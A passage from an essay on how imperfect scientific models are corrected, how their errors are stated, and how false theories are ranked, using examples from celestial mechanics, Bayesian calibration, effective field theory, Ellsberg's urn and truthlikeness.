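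Often the missing source was something astronomers had long known about. Jupiter and Saturn stray from their expected positions in a cycle of nearly 900 years, and at its peak Saturn is out of place by twice the width of the Moon. Jupiter overtakes Saturn about every twenty years. As the two planets approach, Jupiter speeds up and Saturn slows down, and as they separate the opposite happens. These effects would cancel if the orbits were circles with the same centre, but the orbits are slightly off-centre, so the planets are not equally far apart before and after they pass. Two out of every three meetings fall on the same side of the orbits, where the imbalance has the same direction, and it takes some 450 years for the majority to move to the other side. Astronomers had known the approximate shape of both orbits since antiquity, but nobody realised it had this effect until Pierre-Simon Laplace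 worked it out in 1785.

### Neptune and Vulcan

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. By the mid-1840s, the planet was about two arcminutes from its predicted position. Jupiter and Saturn shift Uranus's position by more than this, so astronomers could see the discrepancy clearly only after they had allowed for both. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each assumed that an unknown planet was responsible and calculated where it must be. In 1846, observers in Berlin pointed a telescope where Le Verrier had indicated and found Neptune.

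Neptune had effects besides the discrepancy in Uranus's motion that it was proposed to explain. It was visible as a disc, had a moon, and slightly disturbed Saturn's motion. Le Verrier and Adams nevertheless gave it too large a mass and too elongated an orbit. These errors had little effect on its predicted position because Uranus had passed Neptune in 1821, in the middle of the period that the observations covered. The discrepancy was enough to show where to look for Neptune, but not to determine its mass and orbit accurately.

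In 1859, Le Verrier announced that Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, was slowly shifting around the Sun faster than Newton's law implied. One explanation was another planet, even closer to the Sun. A French country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun that year, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, against the Sun's disc and during eclipses, but never confirmed that it existed.

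Le Verrier had reasoned the same way in both cases, but Neptune turned out to have effects besides the one that had led him to propose it, and Vulcan didn't.

### Forty-three arcseconds

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb remeasured the discrepancy in 1882. After allowing for the Earth's wobble, he found that Mercury's perihelion moves about 575 arcseconds a century, an arcsecond being 1/3,600 of a degree. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these. The remaining 43 are about a fortieth of the Moon's apparent width.

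By Box's advice, this error would seem too small to worry about. It hardly mattered for navigation, but it mattered a great deal to anyone who wanted to know whether Newton's law was exact. Astronomers at the time also knew of several other disagreements, in the motions of the Moon and two comets, and Smith quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that no single disagreement "waves a flag" to show that it is important. Box's advice to worry selectively is sound when a model has a stated purpose, but it is harder to follow when the purpose is to find out whether a theory is right, because investigators can't tell in advance which small errors will matter.

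Newcomb considered several possible sources and rejected them all. For example, if the Sun were flattened enough to cause the discrepancy, the flattening would have been visible. But he had to produce accurate tables of the planets' positions for the US Navy, so he used a patch. Newton had shown that if gravity varies with distance raised to the power n, a planet in a nearly circular orbit travels

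360°/√(3 + n)

from one farthest point to the next. When n is −2, this is exactly 360°, and the orbit stays where it is. Newcomb's patch amounted to changing n to −2.0000001612. That adds about a tenth of an arcsecond to each orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, which gives the missing 43.

The patch also implied corrections for Venus, the Earth and Mars, which Newcomb had not chosen it to fit. These were all within the uncertainty of his measurements, so he had no reason to reject it on their account. But by 1903, Ernest Brown had calculated the Moon's motion precisely enough to show that n could differ from −2 by no more than about a quarter of the amount needed to explain Mercury's orbit.

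In November 1915, Albert Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds. He could not adjust any number in the theory to get this result, and an earlier version had given only 18. Later measurements of the other planets also favoured general relativity over the patch. The figures below show the extra motion of the perihelion in arcseconds per century.

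| Planet | Newcomb's patch | General relativity | Later measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.37 | 42.98 | 43.1 |
| Venus | 16.98 | 8.61 | 8.65 |
| Earth | 10.45 | 3.84 | 3.85 |
| Mars | 5.55 | 1.35 | 1.36 |

### What survived Einstein

General relativity contradicts some of Newton's basic assumptions, for example that there is always a fact about whether two distant events happen at the same time. But Smith found that astronomers did not have to redo two centuries of work. Neptune is still the reason Uranus strays from its path, and the off-centre orbits of Jupiter and Saturn still produce their 900-year cycle. Smith calls such causes "details that make a difference". They stayed in place, and their effects stayed the same to within the accuracy of the observations.

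Einstein's evidence depended on Newton's law. Nobody can observe the 43 arcseconds directly, because they are what remains after subtracting the 532 calculated from Newton's law from the observed 575. If general relativity had changed the combined effect of the other planets to 500, it would have had to account for 75 arcseconds instead of 43. Einstein had required his theory to give nearly the same results as Newton's wherever gravity is weak and steady, but Smith stresses that a successful theory might still have forced astronomers to withdraw some of the sources they had already identified.

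Newton's law turned out not to be exact, and it did not last as a universal law. The conclusions astronomers drew from it about particular planets have lasted better. These are less ambitious claims. A statement that Neptune disturbs Uranus's motion by a certain amount, to within an arcsecond or so, can be true even if the law used to calculate it is only approximate. Smith does not think these conclusions are entirely independent of the law, because nobody could work out Neptune's effect without some theory of gravity.

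Smith also admits that no evidence could rule out a future theory that overturns these conclusions. If such a theory were right, a long series of successes would have to be coincidence, including every case in which a small discrepancy became clear only after astronomers had allowed for the larger ones. There is a further dispute over whether the survival of such conclusions shows that science is converging on the truth. Smith declines to extend his findings to other sciences.

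Repeatedly correcting a model reduces its errors in the cases people observe, but does not show whether it will fail in cases unlike any of them. For two hundred years, nearly all the evidence about gravity came from the solar system, where gravity is weak and steady. Astronomers could not have known that this sample was unrepresentative.

### Telling progress from patching

Anyone can save a model by adding an assumption for each failure. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made fun of this in 1970 with an imaginary astronomer whose planet strays from its predicted path. Rather than give up the theory, the astronomer proposes that an unseen planet is pulling the first one off course. When telescopes fail to find the unseen planet, the astronomer proposes that a cloud of dust is hiding it, and when a satellite finds no cloud, that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments.

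By Lakatos's test, a change to a theory is progressive if it leads to a new prediction and observers then confirm at least part of it. A line of research is degenerating if investigators only ever adjust the theory to fit results they already have. Proposing Neptune was progressive by this test. Proposing Vulcan also led to a new prediction, but observers never confirmed it. Newcomb's change to the exponent had a consequence for the Moon that was false.

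General relativity is a harder case because astronomers had known about the 43 arcseconds for decades before Einstein explained them. Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed in 1973 that a known fact can count as new if the theorist did not design the theory to explain it. Einstein was mainly trying to extend his earlier theory of relativity to accelerated motion, although Smith notes that he used Mercury to check his work along the way. In any case, general relativity also predicted how much the Sun bends starlight, and astronomers confirmed this during the eclipse of 1919.

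The test works much better in hindsight. Neptune and Vulcan looked equally promising before anyone had searched for them, and 56 years passed between Le Verrier's announcement about Mercury and Einstein's explanation. Paul Feyerabend objected that a test with no time limit can never show when to give up on a programme. Lakatos accepted that people may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, as long as they are open about its record.

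Some discrepancies disappear when the calculation is redone, with no change to the theory. For much of the twentieth century, small errors in the predicted position of Uranus led astronomers to look for another planet. In 1993, Myles Standish recalculated the orbit using a better value for Neptune's mass from a spacecraft, and the errors disappeared. Newcomb had also reported a discrepancy in the orbit of Venus, and the physicist Harold Jeffreys questioned general relativity in the 1910s because the theory did not explain it. That discrepancy disappeared too when R. L. Duncombe recalculated the orbit in the 1950s. Revising the law of gravity to fit either discrepancy would have made the law less accurate.

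A term added only to fit the observations can still be useful if everyone can see that this is why it was added. Brown's theory of the Moon, published in 1919, contained more than 1,400 terms that he and George William Hill had derived from the law of gravity. Brown added one more only to match the observations, and its name, the "Great Empirical Term", made that clear. Without it, the Moon's predicted position was off by up to about fifteen arcseconds, in a cycle of roughly 225 years.

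Brown asked whether an unknown force was acting on the Moon or whether the Earth was turning unevenly. Astronomers told the time by the Earth's rotation, so if the rotation was uneven, their clock was wrong, and everything in the sky would seem to run fast or slow together. The error would be largest for the Moon, which moves fastest across the sky, and about a third as large for Mercury. In 1939, Harold Spencer Jones allowed for the effect that Einstein had explained in the observations of Mercury and found the same 225-year pattern at about a third of the size. He also found it in the motions of Venus and the Sun. Astronomers stopped using the Earth's rotation as their standard of time, and atomic clocks later confirmed that the rotation is irregular.

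Smith argues that this episode was better evidence for the theory than a perfect fit would have been. Astronomers fit some of the numbers in their calculations to observations, so a close match partly results from that fitting. If Brown had hidden the error by adjusting the other terms, his tables might have looked just as accurate, but Spencer Jones would have had no clear pattern to look for in the motion of Mercury.

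## How a model can state its own gaps

Brown's Great Empirical Term showed other astronomers how large the gap in the theory of the Moon was. Emanuel Derman, a physicist who became a financial modeller, recommends the same openness for models in general. "All models sweep dirt under the rug," he writes in *Dirt Under The Rug*, and a good one makes the dirt explicit. His example is the Black–Scholes model, which traders use to price options (rights to buy or sell a share later at a price agreed now). The model assumes that share prices follow a particular random pattern. They don't, but its users know that it assumes this.

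A trader who has only a list of a model's false assumptions still has to guess whether its price is off by 1% or 50%. Modellers can be more precise. They can estimate the size of a model's error, state the conditions under which the error stays small, or build a model that leaves some questions unanswered. Each of these openly gives up exactness or completeness, but a statement about a model's limits can itself be correct, in which case it never needs to be revised.

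### A term for the model's error

In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published a method for drawing conclusions from a computer model that is known to be imperfect. Kennedy and O'Hagan illustrated it with data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Siberia. They treated each observation as a sum:

observation = model output + discrepancy + noise,

or, in symbols, z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

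- x stands for the conditions of the observation, such as the distance from the accident.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, whose values the investigators want to learn.
- η(x, θ) is the model's output under those conditions with those parameters.
- δ(x) is the discrepancy, the error that remains even when the parameters are right.
- ε is noise, which varies from one measurement to the next.

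Their full equation also multiplies the model output by an adjustable factor, as Li and Xiong (2026) note in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*.

Taking enough measurements averages out the noise but not the discrepancy. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the residuals form a smooth or correlated pattern. The ice-cream kiosk's weekend sales formed such a pattern.

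Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied what happens when investigators leave the term out. Their example, which O'Hagan (2015) presents in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, is a simple machine that turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency before friction takes effect. The true value of β is 0.65, but friction reduces the actual work to

0.65x / (1 + 0.05x).

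At an effort of 4, for example, the machine does 2.17 units of work instead of the ideal 2.6. The table shows what investigators would conclude about β if they observed efforts between 0.1 and 4 and ignored this discrepancy. The standard deviation measures how unsure they would be.

| Observations | Estimate of β | Standard deviation | Distance from 0.65, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
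| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 | No limit |

More data make the investigators more confident in a wrong value. They can notice the problem by repeating the estimate over different ranges of effort. With unlimited data, the estimate is 0.605 for efforts up to 2 and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6, whereas a real constant would be the same in both ranges.

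When a model has the wrong form, data that improve one estimate can worsen another. In another of O'Hagan's examples, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. If investigators fit a slightly wrong model to 91 readings from the first unit of time, they predict a peak temperature of 19.4, but the true peak is 12.2. Readings that continue to time 4 bring the predicted peak to 11.9, but they also raise the estimate of the initial heating rate from 10.6 to 12.8, further from the true rate of 10.

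### Why data cannot settle the discrepancy

Kennedy and O'Hagan represented the discrepancy by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that usually makes smooth curves more probable than jagged ones. When Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan added such a term to the simple machine, the estimate of β became much less certain. Extra data no longer made investigators confident in the wrong value, but the estimate still missed the true value of 0.65.

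The trouble is that for any value of β, some discrepancy makes up the difference exactly. Here are the discrepancies that two values of β would require:

| Effort | Actual work | Discrepancy if β = 0.65 | Discrepancy if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | −0.031 | +0.119 |
| 2 | 1.182 | −0.118 | +0.182 |
| 4 | 2.167 | −0.433 | +0.167 |

Both combinations fit perfectly, so no number of observations can decide between them. The result depends partly on the investigators' initial assumptions about the discrepancy. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) warns that these assumptions can keep affecting the parameters however much data the investigators collect.

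mogp-emulator's *Why Model Discrepancy?*, a guide for modellers, denies that the discrepancy has a "true" value at all, and regards it as a manageable stand-in for a very complicated difference. That seems right when a parameter has no physical meaning and modellers adjust it only to improve the fit. But β is the rate at which the machine would turn very small efforts into work, so there is a fact about how much error is left over once β is right.

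An engineer who knows about friction can choose between the two columns. Friction only wastes effort, so the machine can't do more work than the model allows, which rules out the positive discrepancies. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan put this kind of knowledge into the calculation by requiring the discrepancy to be zero at zero effort, to start out flat, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The flat start matters most because it is possible only if β = 0.65. Actual work initially rises by 0.65 per unit of effort, so if β were 0.5, the discrepancy would start with a slope of 0.15.

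*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) reports that the method performs well with these requirements, but that such detailed knowledge of a discrepancy's slope is hard to obtain. It considers a weaker assumption, that the discrepancy averages zero over some range. For the simple machine, assuming this over efforts from 0.2 to 4 gives β = 0.574, hardly better than ignoring the discrepancy. Assuming it over efforts from 0.2 to 1, where friction matters less, gives 0.628. So the weaker assumption helps only people who know where the model is nearly right.

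Within the range of the data, investigators can predict well without finding the right parameter, because the discrepancy term corrects the model wherever there are observations nearby. Beyond that range, even the right parameter may not help. At an effort of 6, the machine does 3 units of work. The model gives 3.9 with the true β of 0.65 and about 3.4 with the false value of 0.565, so the false value predicts better. O'Hagan concludes that extrapolation needs good knowledge of the discrepancy both inside and outside the range of the data, which is hard to get. Extrapolation can sometimes work, though. Li and Xiong accurately predicted how mirrors used in making computer chips would respond to temperatures far above those in their data.

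Modellers can learn about some of a model's error by experimenting on the model itself. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, call this part of the error internal discrepancy. Modellers can estimate it by solving the equations on a finer grid, varying numbers they normally hold fixed, or adding a little randomness at each step. External discrepancy is the error that such experiments can't detect, such as the effect of a process left out of the model. Modellers have to estimate that part by judgement, for example by imagining an improved version of the model and asking how different its results would probably be.

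Rough knowledge of how a model goes wrong can be enough to improve its estimates. Jaiswal, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian model-data comparison incorporating theoretical uncertainties*, simulated a ball falling from a tower for one second. Air resistance held its final speed to about 4.8 metres per second, rather than 9.8. They then estimated the strength of gravity and the ball's initial speed using a model without air resistance. With no discrepancy term to account for the model's error, the estimates were wrong, and their uncertainty shrank as the researchers added measurements of speed and acceleration to those of height. Next, they added a term that could grow with time, because air resistance matters little while the ball is slow. The estimates' uncertainty ranges then included the true values, and one version nearly recovered them.

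That version fitted the later measurements badly, as it should have. The model has no air resistance, so it can match the end of the fall only with a wrong value for gravity. Jaiswal and colleagues only had to know where the model was most reliable, not how large its error was.

### Stating where a model holds

A model's domain of validity is the range of conditions where its error stays below a stated size. Particle physicists have a systematic way to work out this range. They describe particles and forces with field theories, whose basic quantities have values at every point of space and time. An effective field theory leaves out whatever happens above a certain energy, called the cutoff or breakdown scale. High energies correspond to short distances, so the theory also leaves out the finest details.

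The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi proposed an early example in the 1930s to explain a kind of radioactive decay. In Fermi's theory, four particles interact at a single point. In fact they exchange another particle, the W boson, whose mass is equivalent to an energy of about 80 GeV (one GeV is roughly the energy in the mass of a proton). If Q is the energy exchanged divided by 80 GeV, then, well below the cutoff,

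full strength / Fermi's strength = 1 / (1 − Q²) = 1 + Q² + Q⁴ + …

Fermi's theory keeps only the 1, so its value is too low by a fraction Q² of the full strength. At a tenth of the cutoff the error is 1%, and at half the cutoff it is 25%. In the decay of a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, the energies are so low that the error is at most about two parts in a million.

Here physicists can calculate the error because they now know about the W boson. More remarkably, they can often estimate an error without knowing what the theory omits. Furnstahl, Klco and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying truncation errors in effective field theory*, write a measurable quantity X as

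X = X₀ (c₀ + c₁Q + c₂Q² + c₃Q³ + …).

X₀ is the typical size of the quantity, and Q is the momentum of the particles divided by the breakdown scale. Physicists calculate the coefficients c₀, c₁ and so on or fit them to data, and experience suggests that they are usually neither huge nor tiny. If physicists stop after the term with Q, the first term they neglect is therefore about Q², which is again 1% when the momentum is a tenth of the breakdown scale and 25% when it is half.

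All the later terms are missing too. If every coefficient is about 1, the omitted terms add up to

Q² + Q³ + Q⁴ + … = Q² / (1 − Q),

the formula that *From bare two-nucleon interaction to nuclear matter and finite nuclei* (2025) uses. At a tenth of the cutoff this is 1.1%, close to the simple estimate. At half the cutoff it is 50%, twice the simple estimate. Fermi's theory does better because its series has only even powers. For one calculated energy of −665 MeV (an MeV is a thousandth of a GeV), the formula gives an uncertainty of about 233 MeV, or more than a third. Being open about an error doesn't make it small.

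Physicists who calculate nuclear forces often put the breakdown scale at about 600 MeV and, as in *High-precision nuclear forces from chiral EFT* (2019), assume that the first neglected term dominates the error. Furnstahl and colleagues expressed this assumption in terms of probabilities. They treated the coefficients as random numbers with a common typical size, estimated that size from the coefficients already calculated, and worked out how large the missing terms were likely to be. They conceded that their starting assumptions are subjective, but argued that physicists had already been making them without writing them down, which made them impossible to test.

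Physicists can check the resulting error bars by calculating the next term in each series. If they have given many 68% ranges, about 68% of the new results should fall inside them. Melendez, Wesolowski and Furnstahl (2017), in *Bayesian truncation errors in chiral effective field theory*, tested the assumptions statistically for collisions between neutrons and protons. The assumptions held except where the mathematical device that suppresses high momenta had distorted the series. Where they held, the data also supported a breakdown scale close to the one physicists had assumed.

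An estimate of what a theory omits is itself a model, and it can be badly wrong. Similar estimates suggest that the energy of empty space should be more than fifty powers of ten larger than the measured value, and physicists don't agree on why.

### Theories that need no cutoff

The probabilities that Fermi's theory predicts grow with energy, and at several hundred GeV they exceed 100%. Physicists therefore knew from the theory itself that it had to fail at or below that energy, long before anyone detected a W boson in 1983. It actually fails at around 80 GeV, where experimenters can produce the W boson itself.

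If every realistic field theory had a limit of this kind, then for purely mathematical reasons field theories could not give a final account of nature. Some theories do need a cutoff. To build one called φ⁴, mathematicians put it on a grid and then shrink the grid's spacing to zero. In 2021 Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin published a proof that in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) this leaves a theory in which nothing interacts.

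But in October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, without the quarks they act on. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reviewed the result in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. A computer could confirm that the proof was valid, but the reviewers had to check that the theory in the theorem was Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI's own test of this was slightly too weak, so they set stronger tests, which the theory passed. They also criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier work behind the proof.

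So not every field theory needs a cutoff to make sense. This removes a mathematical objection to a final theory, but it doesn't show that Yang–Mills theory is true of nature at all energies. The real strong force involves quarks, and at high enough energies gravity should matter too. Newton's mechanics also makes mathematical sense at any speed, but is badly wrong near the speed of light. In one respect a well-defined theory is harder to use safely than Fermi's, because its equations don't show where it will fail. Physicists have to learn that from experiments or a better theory.

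### Leaving a question open

Discrepancy terms and cutoffs both attach an error to an answer, but sometimes people have no basis for an answer. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist studying decisions, described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, so someone who knows only this can't work out the chance of drawing a black ball.

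A bettor who must give a single number for the chance of drawing a black ball will probably choose 1/3, by symmetry. The chance of drawing a red ball is also 1/3, but the bettor knows that from counting, so using the same number for black hides the bettor's ignorance of the mixture. The bettor can instead use a set of probability distributions, one for each possible mixture of black and yellow. In every distribution the chance of red is 1/3 and the chance of "black or yellow" is 2/3, while the chance of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the set. This model is incomplete, but everything it implies about the urn is correct.

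A bettor still has to make decisions. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out the conditions under which a person's choices follow a worst-case rule. Under this rule, the person works out each option's expected value under every distribution in the set and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If a winning bet pays $90, the expected value in dollars is the number of winning balls.

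| The bet wins if the ball is | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $30 | $30 |
| Black | $0 | $60 |
| Red or yellow | $30 | $90 |
| Black or yellow | $60 | $60 |

The rule ranks red above black, and "black or yellow" above "red or yellow". Many people make these choices, but no single probability distribution can justify both, because the first makes sense only if red is more likely than black, and the second only if the reverse is true.

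Critics regard this as a mistake. The second pair of bets is the first pair with an extra prize for yellow, and they argue that adding the same prize to both bets should not reverse anyone's preference. Defenders reply that adding yellow to the bet on black gives exactly 60 winning balls, while adding it to the bet on red makes the number of winning balls unknown.

More awkwardly, the worst-case rule can lead the bettor to reverse a preference after learning something. Suppose the bettor has chosen "black or yellow", then hears that the ball isn't yellow and can switch to "red or yellow". If there are k black balls, the chance of red is now 30/(30 + k), which is at least 1/3, while the chance of black could still be zero. So the rule now favours switching, although the two bets differ only when the ball isn't yellow and the bettor had already preferred "black or yellow".

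### Worlds too large to model

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism from 2020 onwards, in research on the theory of artificial agents. It extends sets of distributions and the worst-case rule to learners that act in the world over a long time. An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each giving a probability to everything the learner might observe, and shifts belief towards those that predict well. The standard guarantees that this works assume that one of the hypotheses is true. A learner that is smaller than the world and part of it is unlikely to have a complete and true hypothesis on its list.

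In infra-Bayesianism a hypothesis can be a set of distributions, so it can leave most things unspecified. For example, a learner might see an endless string of 0s and 1s in which every second digit is 0 and the others come from a process too complicated to model. One hypothesis could be the set of all distributions in which every second digit is 0. This hypothesis is true, and the learner can use it without any theory of the other digits. Kosoy and Appel showed that, under certain conditions, such a learner will eventually do nearly as well as it could in the worst case allowed by any true hypothesis on its list. One condition is that the learner can recover from early mistakes.

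Their way of learning from evidence also solves the bettor's problem. The learner keeps a record of what its plan would have earned in the possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. After hearing that the ball isn't yellow, the bettor still counts the 60 − k yellow balls that would have won. Black then scores k + (60 − k) = 60 whatever k is, while red scores 30 + (60 − k), which could be as low as 30, so the bettor stays with black.

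Declining to predict which door Anna will use is useful too, because she always takes whichever one the forecaster says she won't. A forecaster who says only that Anna will use one of the two doors will be right whichever she takes. Planning for the worst case also makes sense when someone is trying to prove the forecaster wrong.

Most of the world isn't adversarial, and the most common objection to the worst-case rule is that it is too cautious. Someone who follows it would take a certain $1 over the bet on black, because there might be no black balls, even though the bet could be worth $60. If the set of distributions is wide enough, the rule gives no guidance. A person may die crossing the road or staying at home, and if no probability is ruled out, both options have the same worst case.

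One response is to give some weight to the best case. If the worst case counts for 90% and the best for 10%, the bet on black is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 60 = $6, so the bettor takes it. But nothing in the urn determines the weights. Under another rule, the bettor rejects an option only if some alternative is better under every distribution in the set. This rule is less pessimistic, but it leaves the bettor undecided between red and black.

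Supporters of infra-Bayesianism reply, more convincingly, that the learner can become less cautious as it gains experience. If outcomes are regularly better than the worst case, a more specific hypothesis can describe that regularity, and a learner with this hypothesis on its list can come to rely on it. The learner then stays cautious only where it has found no pattern. This answers the charge for a learner with plenty of time and hypotheses, but it is less help to someone who can bet on the urn only once.

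### Gaps nobody has thought of

People can state only the gaps they suspect. Goldstein and colleagues include in external discrepancy the science that people have "yet to discover", but modellers can allow for it only by increasing their estimate of the error by an amount they think reasonable. In the simple machine example, a smooth discrepancy curve allows for friction that grows with effort, but it assigns almost no probability to the machine working well up to an effort of 5 and then jamming. In an effective field theory, physicists set the cutoff at the lowest energy where they believe something is missing, so an undiscovered light particle could make their predictions wrong at energies far below the cutoff.

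Sets of distributions have the same weakness. The urn model leaves the probabilities of black and yellow open, but it gives a blue ball zero probability. The bettor could add "some other colour" to the list, but would then need an upper limit for its probability. Any limit below 100% is a guess, and without a limit the model no longer gives any information about red either.

Past mistakes offer some help. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, with later, better values, and found that physicists had often understated their errors. Someone who knows how often this has happened in a field can widen the field's error bars to match. But this assumes that the next surprise will be about as large as earlier ones, and it doesn't show what the surprise will be. Philosophers use the term "unconceived alternatives" for theories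 that nobody has thought of yet. When Marcet measured the temperature of steam in 1842, he could have stated an error for every influence he knew about, but he would have left out dust because he didn't know it mattered.

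## What makes one false model better than another

Revising a model is worthwhile only if the new version is better than the old one. If both are false, "better" cannot mean "true", so people who favour endless revision need another way to rank models. They could rank them by how close they are to the truth, how close their equations are to the true ones, or how useful they are for a particular purpose.

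### Closeness to the truth

The solar system has eight planets. Someone who says there are nine is wrong, but much less wrong than someone who says there are nine billion. "Nine" even seems a better answer than "zero or more", which is true but almost uninformative. Philosophers call a claim's closeness to the truth its truthlikeness, or verisimilitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), they began to study it seriously only in the 1960s, after most of them had given up hope of infallible knowledge. Anyone who thinks that science aims at truth and makes progress, but that its theories are probably all false, must hold that some false theories are closer to the truth than others.

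Popper offered the first definition of closeness to the truth in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). He divided a theory's consequences into true and false ones. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A implies every truth that B implies, implies no falsehood that B doesn't, and does better than B on at least one of these counts.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by Popper's definition of truthlikeness, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose theories A and B are both false, and let f be a falsehood that A implies.

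- If A implies some truth a that B doesn't, then A also implies "a and f". This is false, because f is false. B doesn't imply it, because B would then imply a. So A has a false consequence that B lacks.
- If B implies some falsehood g that A doesn't, then B also implies "if f, then g". Logicians count this as true, because f is false. A doesn't imply it, because A implies f and would then imply g as well. So B has a true consequence that A lacks.

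A false theory therefore can't gain a truth without gaining a falsehood, or lose a falsehood without losing a truth. For example, "There are nine planets" implies that there are fewer than a hundred, which is true and doesn't follow from "There are nine billion planets". It also implies "There are fewer than a hundred planets, and exactly nine", which is false and doesn't follow from the nine-billion theory.

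Comparing false theories only by their true consequences, as Popper was tempted to do, would let people improve any false theory by adding any claim at all. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "There are nine planets", because it has all the true consequences of the shorter claim and some additional ones.

### Counting errors

Tichý suggested counting errors instead. Suppose the only questions about the weather are whether it is hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. That makes eight possibilities. If it is in fact hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy and windy" contains one error and "cold, dry and still" contains three.

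A vaguer claim leaves several possibilities open, and one way to score it is to average their errors. "It is hot" leaves four possibilities open, with 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors, so it scores 1. "It is either hot or cold" leaves all eight possibilities open and scores 1.5. The false claim "hot, rainy and still" has one error, so this method rightly ranks it closer to the truth than "It is either hot or cold", which is true but empty.

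Averaging can favor the less informative of two truths, though. "It is hot, dry or windy" scores 1.43, while "It is hot or dry", which is also true and more informative, scores a worse 1.5. The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed averaging the errors in the best possibility that a claim leaves open with the total errors in all the possibilities it leaves open. This always puts the more informative of two truths closer. But it gives "cold and dry" a score of 3.5 and "cold, dry and still" a score of 3, so adding a further mistake improves the score. Philosophers have not agreed on principles that would single out one measure.

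Miller raised a deeper objection, which applies to any method of counting errors. We can call weather Minnesotan if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and Arizonan if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The true description, "hot, rainy and windy", becomes "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan". The table shows three false theories in both vocabularies.

| Theory | Errors | The same theory in the new words | Errors |
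|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The ranking reverses, although the theories seem to make the same claims about the weather as before. The new words can't be dismissed as artificial just because their definitions are complicated, since someone who had grown up with them could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", which is just as complicated.

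One reply is that some words pick out real divisions in nature and others don't. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong thought that developed science was the best guide to which ones do. Shared effects are some evidence of a real division. Rain wets the ground at any temperature, but it is hard to think of an effect that hot, rainy days and cold, dry days have in common and other days lack. This seems the most natural answer to Miller, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to stay neutral between monism and pluralism, because it assumes that some vocabularies match nature's divisions better than others, which many pluralists would dispute.

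Tichý and Graham Oddie have defended another reply, that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities. In the original vocabulary, "hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and windy" are neighbours, because they differ in one respect. Their supposed translations differ in all three. If a possibility's identity depends partly on its neighbours, at least one of the translations must be wrong, so Miller hasn't reversed the ranking of any theory. But two forecasters using different vocabularies could then stand in the same rain with the same evidence, and one could be close to the truth while the other was far from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that to avoid this, a realist will have to say that some vocabularies are better than others after all.

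Often people don't need a general answer, because their purpose settles which errors to count. A walker deciding what to wear, for example, wants to know about heat, rain and wind. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) argues that truthlikeness has important uses as an informal comparison even if nobody can construct a formal measure of it. Galileo, for example, treated a falling body's acceleration as constant, while Newton's law makes it weaken with height, by about 0.03% per kilometre near the ground. Newton's law isn't exact either, but nobody needs a formula to see that it is closer to the truth about falling bodies. Informal comparison helps less when each of two models does better in some respect that people care about.

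### Judging closeness without knowing the truth

Critics of truthlikeness have posed a dilemma. If people know the truth, they have no need to ask which theory is closer to it, and if they don't, they can't tell. Niiniluoto's answer is that they can estimate closeness by weighting each possible distance by its probability:

expected distance = sum of (probability of each possibility × distance from it).

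Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that tomorrow will be hot, rainy and windy, and a 10% chance that it will be cold, dry and still. The expected number of errors in the claim "hot, rainy and still" is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, while for "cold, dry and windy" it is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. The forecaster is certain that both claims are false but can still say which is probably closer to the truth. This estimate is only as good as the list of possibilities, which can't include theories that nobody has thought of.

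Adding a truth to a false theory can also take it further from the truth. Suppose someone believes that the solar system, which has 8 planets, has either 7 or 100. If they learn, correctly, that it has more than 7, they will conclude that it has 100. The average error of the numbers they consider possible then rises from 46.5 planets to 92.

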